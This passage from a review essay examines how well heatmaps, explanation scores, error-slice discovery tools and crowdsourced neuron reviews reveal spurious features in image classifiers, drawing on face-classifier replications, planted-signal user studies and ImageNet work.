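| Whole face, through VGG-Face | 68% | 78% | 77% | 88% |
| Landmarks | 62% | 68% | 72% | 81% |
| Face blurred to 5 × 5 pixels | 63% | 63% | 72% | 82% |

Both original methods work on new photographs, although Leuner's versions were better for women and Wang and Kosinski's were better for men. With a single photograph, the classifier trained on blurred faces did as well as the one that used facial landmarks, so a classifier can reach that score without detailed facial structure. Because Leuner trained a separate classifier on the blurred faces, this result doesn't show that the VGG-Face classifier used colour and brightness. He could have tested this by giving all the photographs the same brightness and running the VGG-Face classifier again.

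The eyes were the most useful set of landmarks. The outline of the face, which was central to Wang and Kosinski's argument, was the least useful for classifying women and one of the least useful for classifying men.

Leuner tested several of the critics' suggestions. When he balanced the groups of men so that half of each had facial hair, the score hardly changed, and the same was true of glasses, so neither feature alone explains the result for men. The difference in glasses use between gay and straight people was largest among women, but he could not run the test for them because too few straight women wore glasses. Head angles were only weakly correlated with sexual orientation, but he had already excluded photographs taken from more than 10 degrees above or below, and he examined each angle separately.

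He also used two portraits of each of three people, who changed their glasses, facial hair or make-up, as well as the camera angle, between the two. Each of the three classifiers gave both portraits of a person the same label. This is the closest any of the tests came to using counterfactual images, but it used only six photographs, and several attributes changed at once. A score can also change a lot without crossing the threshold between two labels.

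The choice of dating sites may also have confounded Leuner's results. All the straight users came from one site, which had too few gay users, so he added one site for gay men and another for gay women. These supplied about 90% of the gay men's photographs he downloaded and 93% of the gay women's, before he selected the final set. He mentions that sites may compress pictures differently. Blurring would remove most traces of compression, but the sites may also have attracted people from different countries or people who lit their pictures differently. Leuner did not control for race or country, so even the coarse colours left after blurring could partly reflect which site people used.

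### A border of background

Dawei Wang (2022), who is not the Wang of the 2018 study, avoided this problem in *Where Do We Come From?* by taking all his photographs from one US dating site. His sample had 31,762 photographs, with equal numbers of gay and straight people matched by age and number of pictures. He used face-analysis software to measure 12 attributes, including expression, head angle and glasses. Ten of these differed between gay and straight women, and six between gay and straight men.

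In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Wang (2022) covered the face in each photograph, enlarging the mask until only a thin border of background remained. The border still predicted orientation better than chance. So did three numbers giving the overall brightness of red, green and blue, and gay men's pictures were brighter than straight men's. The border contains no part of a person's anatomy, so at least some of the information in these photographs comes from where and how people take them. However, these results don't show how much a classifier relies on the border when the whole face is available, and facial structure could still contribute.

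Kosinski and Wang list both Leuner's thesis and Dawei Wang's article as successful replications. Both studies confirm that a classifier can predict orientation from such photographs, but they weaken the argument that it does so from the shape of the face. Dawei Wang also concludes that people can't protect their privacy by masking or blurring their faces if the rest of the picture reveals the same information.

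An allegation about the original data also remains unresolved. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman passed on an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski had shared. The anonymous analysts put the records in a random order, repeated the selection of photographs, and got scores below 57%. Gelman had not checked their work. The shared files also differ from the originals, because Wang and Kosinski removed some variables and added noise to protect people's anonymity. Leuner and Dawei Wang collected their own photographs, so their results don't depend on whether the allegation is true.

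Photographing everyone in the same way, without glasses or make-up, would rule out most explanations other than facial structure. None of these studies did so, and the evidence from human judges is disputed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people identified gay men from online photographs with 58% accuracy, but only 52% when friends had posted the pictures. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* reports that accuracy in guessing wealth similarly fell from 57% with dating photographs to 51.5% with standardised ones. However, *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences* counts roughly 22 articles since 2007 in which people judged sexual orientation from faces better than chance, and defends the methods of that research.

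## A user study of heatmaps with an unannounced signal

The photographs in the face studies differed in so many ways that nobody could be sure which features the classifiers relied on. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by planting a confounder, which they call a signal, in the training pictures. They then tested whether heatmaps and other explanations would reveal the signal to people who did not know about it.

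### Classifiers with a planted signal

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of children's hands in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they added a signal to the training pictures of one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hands. The signal was a hospital's text tag, two vertical stripes or a blurred background. They call the tag and stripes visible and the blur non-visible, since people are unlikely to notice the blur. All three are pixel-level patterns, so the study did not test concept-level features such as weather.

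To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, the researchers added it to signal-free pictures that the classifier had assigned to other classes, then measured how often the output switched to the signal's class. They counted a classifier as biased if the output switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They compared three kinds of explanation:

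- Heatmaps, from four methods based on how much a small change to each pixel would change the output.
- TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept. The user has to choose the concept and supply example pictures of it.
- Influence functions, which rank the training pictures by how much each affected the classifier's error on a given test picture.

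### What the heatmaps revealed

To compare heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They calculated three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a biased classifier's heatmap of a picture containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
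- The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of a biased and a normal classifier on pictures without the signal. A high value is bad, because someone who inspects only ordinary pictures will see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two classifiers' heatmaps on pictures with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the normal classifier will look biased.

These are the results for the hand X-rays:

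| Measure and signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

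The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well but missed the blur, even in pictures that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps of ordinary pictures do not reveal an unknown signal. The cause-for-concern values support this less clearly, because for three of the four methods they indicate only weak similarity between the biased and normal classifiers' heatmaps of ordinary pictures. The heatmaps may differ only because the networks were trained separately, but none of the paper's tables compares two normal classifiers to check.

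TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between biased and normal classifiers. TCAV can therefore confirm a suspected signal but cannot reveal one that nobody has thought to test. The researchers also tried to generate candidate concepts by automatically cutting pictures into segments. This isolated the tag in only a quarter of the pictures they tried, and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

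Influence functions could be misleading. A common sign of a sound classifier is that the most influential training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, but the biased classifiers did better on this measure than the normal ones.

### False alarms

The heatmaps often marked the tag even when the classifier did not rely on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They put it on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, half of each in another, and none in a third. The classifiers trained on the uneven set learned to use the watermark, and their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer correlated with the label (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

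Yet the heatmaps gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whichever set the classifier had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this importance, depending on the heatmap method. Whether the watermark had been uneven or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no classifier, also highlighted the watermark. Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of the importance values, so their figures don't show whether the watermark counted for or against a class. Still, a highlighted watermark is not enough to show that a classifier relies on it, which requires edited pictures, as in the horse study.

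### What the participants decided

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants looked at a dog-breed classifier's outputs, with one kind of explanation or none, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible signals. The table gives the median ratings.

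| Explanation | Normal classifier, not told | Normal classifier, told | Biased classifier, not told | Biased classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who did not know about the signals never clearly rejected a biased classifier. Among those who knew there might be a signal, only the TCAV group rejected one, with a median of 2, while the SmoothGrad group did not.

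The explanations were somewhat useful to participants who hadn't been warned. Their median rating of the biased classifier was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, and Adebayo and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant. But with influence functions, the median rating of the normal classifier was also 3, so those explanations seem to have made people more doubtful in general. A rating of 3 could also reflect vague unease rather than recognition of the signal. Participants wrote down their reasons, but Adebayo and colleagues do not report how many identified the signal.

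### Ordinary pictures and rare signals

A heatmap can mark a tag only if the picture contains one. Delzer and Bender likewise note that, with relevance propagation, some heatmaps of a biased classifier look reasonable because the confounder is missing from those pictures. Adebayo and colleagues add that the heatmap must also explain the output for the class associated with the tag. If the tag goes with "pre-puberty", a heatmap for another class may not reveal it.

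If a signal is in 1% of the pictures, the chance that *n* randomly chosen pictures all lack it is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one picture with the signal is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Pictures inspected | Chance that at least one has the signal |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

A single odd picture is easy to dismiss. If the signal is in 1% of the pictures, an inspector needs to look at 628 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least three times. The signal is much easier to find in the right class. If there are five classes of equal size and only one contains the signal, it is in 5% of that class, and 59 pictures from the class give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But an inspector can see a signal without noticing it. Researchers long overlooked the source tag on a fifth of the horse photographs, although a random sample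 of 14 would have had a 95% chance of including it.

One way to find a signal that is missing from a picture is to look at the training pictures behind an error. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier trained with a planted red patch mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. An ordinary heatmap could not mark the patch because it wasn't in the sheep picture. The researchers then found the training picture that most influenced the output and mapped which of its pixels were responsible. This map marked the patch. The method had the advantage of starting from a picture that the classifier got wrong.

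A diffuse signal is hard to spot even when it is in every picture. Blur affects the whole background, so a heatmap has no compact mark to outline, and an inspector usually has no heatmap from a normal classifier for comparison. Clark and colleagues found a similar problem with lightness. They darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures in a training set, and the resulting classifiers relied on lightness. Their score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the label. But the importance most heatmap methods gave to lightness depended mainly on the test picture's brightness, and hardly at all on whether the classifier had learned to use lightness.

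### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, responded that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown signal even if people cannot see it. To measure this evidence, they replaced the human inspector with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and predicts whether the classifier being explained is biased.

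They used two sets of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three signals: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. For each signal, they trained 100 biased classifiers and 100 normal ones. They then trained the judge on explanations of 70 classifiers of each kind, labelled "biased" or "normal", and tested it on explanations of the other 30 of each. The judge's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing gives 50%.

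The name comes from the theory behind the score. With equal numbers of both kinds of explanation, the lowest average loss a judge can reach, in bits, is

1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between explanations from biased and normal classifiers. D is 0 if the two kinds of explanation have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because real judges usually fall short of this ideal.

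| Picture set and signal | Heatmaps | Influential training pictures | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The most surprising results come from pictures without the signal, from classes it had never appeared with. On 3dshapes, the judge was right about at least 98% of the heatmaps for these pictures, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps that would help a person. On dSprites, the judge was right about only 59% to 69%.

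Cardozo and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier similarity measures. They made one set of artificial heatmaps that perfectly distinguished biased classifiers from normal ones wherever a difference was possible, and a second set of pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished the two.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues show that heatmaps of ordinary pictures sometimes contain evidence of a signal, which Adebayo and colleagues' similarity scores can't rule out. But the user study tested whether people could act on such evidence, and the reply doesn't contradict its result. Cardozo and colleagues themselves say that people often can't perceive this information.

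Their judge also had help that a real inspector would not have. It was given no description of the signal, but it was trained on 140 classifiers with correct answers. The biased ones all relied on the same signal that it later had to detect. Someone who could assemble such a collection would already know the signal. A harder test would train the judge on classifiers that rely on tags, stripes and noise, then evaluate it on classifiers that rely on something else, such as blur. Even a judge that passed would only detect that a classifier was biased, and a person would still have to find and name the feature.

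*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses such hidden information to test whether a classifier relies on a particular feature, but only one that someone already suspects. To check whether a chest X-ray classifier relies on the patient's sex, its program compares that classifier with one trained on balanced data and another trained to predict sex. The program ranks the regions of the picture by their importance to each classifier and measures how closely the rankings agree. This can reveal reliance on cues that doctors cannot see, but it requires knowing each patient's sex in advance.

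### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap may not help people name a feature. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves. The class depended on whether one short section contained a peak or a dip, and a heatmap marked that section with varying accuracy. With fully accurate heatmaps, participants predicted 69% of the classes correctly on average, compared with 50% by guessing, and only 14 of 51 described the right pattern.

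Some people learned to use the heatmap without being able to say what the AI was doing. Of the 23 participants who predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported none. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that some may have understood the pattern but struggled to describe it. They chose curves so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge of the subject. This choice might make the task harder than recognising a tag in a photograph.

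When the marked section overlapped the correct one by only 70%, average accuracy fell to 54%, but 40% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Asking users whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

People did much better in *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), in which eight machine-learning researchers and engineers investigated errors by CLIP. A program split CLIP's embedding of each picture into automatically named components, such as "woman", and listed those that contributed most to the output. Participants could then weaken or strengthen a component and see how the output changed. Seven of the eight worked out that writing in a picture had misled CLIP, and all eight noticed a gender bias in how it classified people's jobs. All eight corrected the errors, including some whose cause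 they had not identified.

But Labarta and colleagues had selected two cases for each fault and displayed the correct label beside each picture, so their participants did not have to search for a suspicious picture. Participants in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) had even more help. The researchers told them that the classifiers rely on misleading features, gave the example of wolves and snow, and asked them to mark the concepts that seemed irrelevant. For one of the two classifiers, the researchers had also added possible confounders to the list of concepts. Neither setup tests whether people would find a signal in a random sample of pictures, most of which do not contain it.

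## A user study of automatically grouped errors

Most randomly chosen pictures do not contain the feature an inspector needs to find, so slice discovery narrows the search by starting from the classifier's errors. A program computes an embedding of each picture in a labelled test set and looks for groups of similar pictures, called slices, that the classifier often gets wrong. Training pictures would provide few errors because a network usually fits them almost perfectly, as Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) note in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. A person then looks at each slice and describes what its pictures have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often such descriptions are correct.

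Errors can point to a confounder. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays by looking for a chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat the condition. These classifiers often fail on patients without a drain, and a slice of such X-rays would be a clue that they rely on it. But a slice can also arise because a kind of picture is rare in the training set or because many of its training labels are wrong.

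### Domino's mixture model

Domino, the tool that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced, begins by computing a CLIP embedding of each picture. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the test set as if each picture came from one of several slices. Each slice *S*ⱼ has its own share of the pictures, a normal distribution of embeddings around a centre, and its own proportions of true labels and of classifier outputs. For a picture with embedding *z*ᵢ, true label *y*ᵢ and output *ŷ*ᵢ, the model treats these three as independent once the slice is known. The program looks for the slices that maximise

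ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*S*ⱼ) · P(*z*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) · [ P(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) · P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) ]ᵞ.

It does this by alternating between estimating how likely each picture is to belong to each slice and adjusting the slices to fit those estimates.

The exponent γ sets how much errors count compared with similarity. Suppose a classifier missed the giraffe in a photograph, which could belong to either of two equally large slices of giraffe pictures. The classifier misses 20% of giraffes in the first slice and 60% in the second, but the photograph's embedding is eight times as likely in the first. With γ = 1, the photograph probably belongs to the first slice, because 8 × 0.2 is more than 0.6. With γ = 10, it almost certainly belongs to the second, because (0.6 / 0.2)¹⁰ is about 59,000, far more than 8. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 and advise lowering it if the slices seem incoherent.

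Domino fits 25 slices and returns those in which the proportions of outputs differ most from the proportions of true labels. To name a slice, it subtracts the average embedding of the most common class from the slice's average embedding, then picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the difference.

The subtraction removes what the whole class has in common. For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for stop signs and one for snow, and a slice averaged (0.9, 0.6) while stop signs in general averaged (0.9, 0.1). Without the subtraction, "stop sign" (1, 0) scores 0.9 and "snow" (0, 1) scores 0.6. With it, the slice becomes (0, 0.5), so "stop sign" scores 0 and "snow" scores 0.5.

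Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known slices, in photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. It identified the slice in 36% of cases. For photographs, the top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the errors. However, when the cause was a correlation between the label and another feature, the mixture model did worse than sorting the pictures by true label and the classifier's output. If a classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will have no drain, so a list of its misses is a fairly good slice.

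### PlaneSpot

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which uses the classifier's embedding instead of CLIP's. PlaneSpot reduces each embedding to two coordinates, adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and fits a mixture model to these three numbers. It ranks the resulting groups by error rate times number of errors, so a group with 40 errors in 100 pictures (a score of 16) ranks above one with 15 errors in 20 (11.25).

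Plumb and colleagues planted faults in classifiers by mislabelling chosen groups of training pictures. PlaneSpot found 88% of the faults with computer-drawn pictures and 48% with photographs, compared with 64% and 38% for Domino. With the drawn pictures, both tools often failed by merging two faults into one group.

Using the classifier's own embedding may help with confounders. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that it was generally much worse than CLIP's embedding for finding slices, but the difference was far smaller when the errors came from a correlation. They reason that a classifier that relies on a feature will probably represent it in its embedding.

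### Fifteen people and 60 groups of pictures

Johnson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They planted no confounder because they wanted to study naturally occurring errors. They chose five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and ran both tools on test photographs containing each one, so every error was a miss. They took the top four slices per object from each tool, 40 in all, and added 20 groups of randomly chosen misses for comparison.

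The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each described 12 of the 60 groups, which gave 180 descriptions, three per group. Participants first saw 40 random photographs of the object and the classifier's accuracy on it. They then saw 20 photographs from a group, with the misses outlined in red. They wrote one description that fitted as many of the photographs as possible, marked the ones it fitted, and rated how difficult this was. They did not know which method had produced the group.

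To check a description such as "giraffes with zebras", let *D* be all the test pictures of giraffes and Φ those that also contain zebras. The performance gap is

Gap(Φ) = accuracy on *D* − accuracy on Φ,

and Johnson and colleagues counted the description as correct if the gap was more than 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

Finding every picture that fits each of 180 descriptions would have taken too long, so they estimated the gap from samples. For each description, they used CLIP to rank the pictures of the object by similarity to it, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted. They set aside descriptions with fewer than 15 such pictures, which left 136. To estimate the accuracy on *D*, they used the 100 pictures closest to a phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". CLIP seems to favour clear views, since the classifier recognised 88% of the broccoli in this sample but only 58% in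 all the broccoli pictures. They used CLIP for both samples to try to cancel out this bias.

Of the descriptions they could check, 73% were correct for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random misses. Only the difference between Domino and random misses was statistically significant. Johnson and three co-authors had developed PlaneSpot, so a preference for their own tool can't explain Domino's lead. The result for random misses shows that people can sometimes find a real weakness without automatic grouping.

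### Descriptions that fit the slice but not the classifier

Participants found the tools' slices easier to describe than random misses, and their descriptions fitted more of the pictures, about 13 out of 20 compared with 9. But the number of pictures that a description fitted did not predict whether it was correct (the rank correlation was 0.06), although earlier researchers had often taken this kind of coherence as a sign that a slice was useful. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two tools' slices.

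An invented example shows how this can happen. A detector looks for stop signs in 1,000 photographs that all contain one, and 200 of them show snow. It has trouble only when something such as a branch partly covers the sign.

| Photographs | Number | Signs detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, sign partly covered | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Snow, sign in full view | 176 | 174 | 99% |
| No snow, sign partly covered | 96 | 24 | 25% |
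| No snow, sign in full view | 704 | 696 | 99% |

The detector finds 180 of the 200 stop signs in snow and 720 of the 800 others, which is 90% in both cases, so snow makes no difference. Snow scenes have similar embeddings, though, and a tool that gives errors a high weight will separate the 20 snow scenes with missed signs from the 180 where the detector found the sign. Suppose it returns a slice of 18 missed signs in snow and two missed signs against a white sky. "Stop signs in snow" fits 18 of the 20 pictures, but it wrongly suggests that the detector does worse in snow. Domino's phrase matching could easily choose the same description, because snow is much more common in the slice than in pictures of stop signs generally.

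If 16 of the 18 snow scenes and both of the other pictures show a partly covered sign, "partly covered stop signs" also fits 18 of the 20 pictures. The performance gap can distinguish the two descriptions even though coherence can't. The gap is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 for snow and 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 for covered signs. Comparing slices might also help, since covered signs would appear in slices of city streets and country roads, where there is no snow.

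Johnson and colleagues suspect that their participants' mistakes had a similar cause. The tools look for errors, so a slice may contain the few pictures of a group that the classifier got wrong and leave out the many it got right. Some participants asked to see more than the 20 pictures in the slice, and one wanted to test a description by retrieving other pictures that fitted it.

### Different descriptions of the same slice

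All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the tools' slices. For example, they agreed on "broccoli on pizza" for one of PlaneSpot's slices. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

Some of the differences were probably small. Two annotators decided which descriptions meant the same thing, and they were told to treat "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" as different, because a picture could fit the second but not the first. Even so, at least one annotator judged 48 pairs equivalent, and the other disagreed about 22 of them. Johnson and colleagues counted those 22 pairs as equivalent, so a stricter count would have found more disagreement among the participants.

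Asking participants for a single concept may also have caused some of the disagreement. In a pilot study without this rule, people often named two, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. If a slice mixes two groups, two participants who must each choose one may choose differently without either being wrong. Johnson and colleagues suggest that teams use such differences by discussing several candidate descriptions.

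### How the check affects the results

Fifteen students are a small sample, and experts looking at pictures from their own field might do better. The percentages also depend on how the researchers chose the pictures for the check. They repeated the check in two other ways. First, they compared the matching sample with all pictures of the object. Then they kept that comparison but chose the matching sample differently, ranking pictures by how much better they fitted the description than a plain phrase such as "a photo of a giraffe".

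| Check | Random misses | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Compared with all pictures of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Same comparison, with the new ranking | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The order stays the same, and coherence and correctness remain unrelated. But the share of Domino's descriptions that count as correct ranges from about half to almost nine tenths. Excluding descriptions with few matching pictures may also have removed some rare features, which are the hardest to find by other means.

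In this study, a description is correct if it fits a group of images on which the classifier does badly, even if it doesn't name a feature the classifier relies on. For example, a classifier might do badly on images of broccoli on pizza because the broccoli pieces are small, not because of the pizza.

### Features that cause few errors

Slice discovery can find a confounder only where the confounder causes errors. The classifier that relied partly on rain mislabelled almost half of the buses in rain, and those errors would make a useful slice. But it labelled nearly all the trams in rain correctly, so those pictures would not appear in any slice of errors. If the test set had no rainy buses or dry trams, the classifier would make almost no errors, and the tool would have little to group.

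Even when a classifier makes errors, the misclassified pictures may not contain the feature it learned. The rain classifier also mislabelled almost half of the trams in dry weather. A slice of these would look like ordinary trams, and a person would have to notice that none of them was in the rain. Collapsed lungs without a chest drain pose the same problem, although a doctor who knows how the condition is treated may notice that the drain is missing.

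### Newer tools

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made slices more accurate and, in some cases, has addressed the problem of misleading descriptions. Yu and colleagues made coherence an explicit goal. Their program gives each picture a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *l*ᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ · *q*ᵢⱼ,

where *l*ᵢ is the classifier's loss on the picture, *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if picture *j* is among the nearest neighbours of picture *i* and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the importance of coherence. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small. On Domino's test cases with correlations, 47% of the ten most typical pictures in a slice belonged to the known slice, compared with 36% for Domino. But Yu and colleagues put coherence above low accuracy when judging slices, whereas Johnson and colleagues urge developers to put correct descriptions first. The missed signs in snow would still score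 well, because they have high losses and are close neighbours.

Comparing the errors with the classifier's successes would help more. According to *CASPER* (2026), a paper on software testing, a method called LADDER subtracts the average embedding of a class's correctly classified pictures from that of its misclassified ones. In the stop sign example, the subtraction should largely cancel out snow, which appears in 20% of each set, and highlight partly covered signs, which make up 90% of the misses but only 3% of the successes.

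*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with descriptions and then tests them. The program scores how well each object in a photograph fits a description, from 0 to 1, and keeps the description only if errors become more common as the score rises. "Very distant cars" failed this test, while a description of dumpsters that look like trucks passed. "Stop signs in snow" should also fail, because the signs that the detector found in snow would have high scores too. On a set of errors that experts had sorted into groups, 73% of the ten best matches were right, compared with 63% for an earlier tool, HiBug2.

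*GH-ESD* uses language models to write its descriptions, drawing partly on general knowledge of what makes a task difficult and partly on the photographs. General knowledge alone gave a score of 62%, compared with 21% for the photographs alone. The method may therefore be better at confirming expected difficulties than at finding an oddity of one data set, such as a source tag. Zhang and colleagues expect that discovery will require people to work more closely with automatic tools.

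Another approach builds the names into the classifier. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then compute the class from those predictions alone. It groups errors by these predictions and changes one concept at a time to see which ones affect the output and the grouping. On Waterbirds, the bird pictures with pasted backgrounds, the obvious description of one set of errors, "landbirds on water", is too broad, because the network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In one slice of errors, it had also wrongly predicted "medium size", a concept that goes with waterbirds in 94% of cases. The background probably contributes to these errors too. The drawback is that someone has to provide the concepts, usually with labels for each picture.

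Additional records can help too, though the result may still need an expert's interpretation. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, combined Domino's mixture model with radiologists' reports and technical data about chest X-rays. In one test, they mislabelled some of the training X-rays taken from the front. Their program consistently picked out the word "portable", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that X-rays from portable machines are usually taken from the front.

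Researchers still often evaluate these tools without checking what people conclude from them. *HiBug2* (2025) reports a user study in which four practitioners compared the tool with its predecessor, HiBug. All four preferred HiBug2 for the coherence, coverage and usefulness of its slices and for the overall experience, but their preferences don't show whether they would have described the classifier's weaknesses correctly.

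## ImageNet features ranked by machine and judged by people

Slice discovery starts from a classifier's errors, so it can miss a confounder that mostly helps the classifier get the right answer. Three projects instead look for the features that add most to a class's score, whether the output is right or wrong. All three use ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1,300 photographs for each of 1,000 classes. A program picks a few features per class and displays the photographs that show them most strongly. People then decide whether each feature belongs to the object.

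### Five neurons for each class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it, like the fingers in pictures of band-aids. They looked for both kinds among the 2,048 neurons that produce the embedding in a ResNet-50. The network had been trained adversarially, on pictures altered to mislead it. This training makes a network less likely to rely on changes too slight for people to see, so its neurons more often respond to something a person can recognise.

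For each class *i*, the program ranks the neurons by their average contribution to the score. The importance of neuron *j* is

IVᵢⱼ = *r̄*ⱼ · *w*ᵢⱼ,

where *r̄*ⱼ is the neuron's average output over the training pictures that the network assigns to the class, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that connects the neuron to the class in the final layer. A neuron with an average output of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the score on average. The program keeps the five neurons with the highest importance.

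It then displays the five pictures that activate each neuron most, each with a heatmap. It also alters each picture to increase the neuron's output, which exaggerates whatever the neuron responds to. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

### The question put to the crowd

Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw these displays beside the name and definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of the object. They said whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence. Five workers judged each neuron, and the majority decided.

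This is easier than naming the feature, because a worker can see that the highlighted area isn't part of a duck without choosing between "water", "ripples" and "lake".

Singla and Feizi had workers judge 1,160 neurons, five for each of 232 classes. The workers found 160 of them spurious, in 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the review to all 1,000 classes. For the new classes, 137 workers completed about 140 tasks each, at 10 cents per task. In total, 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs were judged spurious, across 357 classes. Each pair needs its own judgement because one neuron can be important for several classes. For example, a neuron that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

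### From five pictures to 260

The workers judged a neuron from five pictures, but the program can compute the neuron's output for every picture. Singla and Feizi took the 65 pictures in a class that activated the neuron most and treated them all as containing the same feature. To check this, they showed workers the five of those 65 pictures with the highest output and the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons (95%), most workers said that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both sets.

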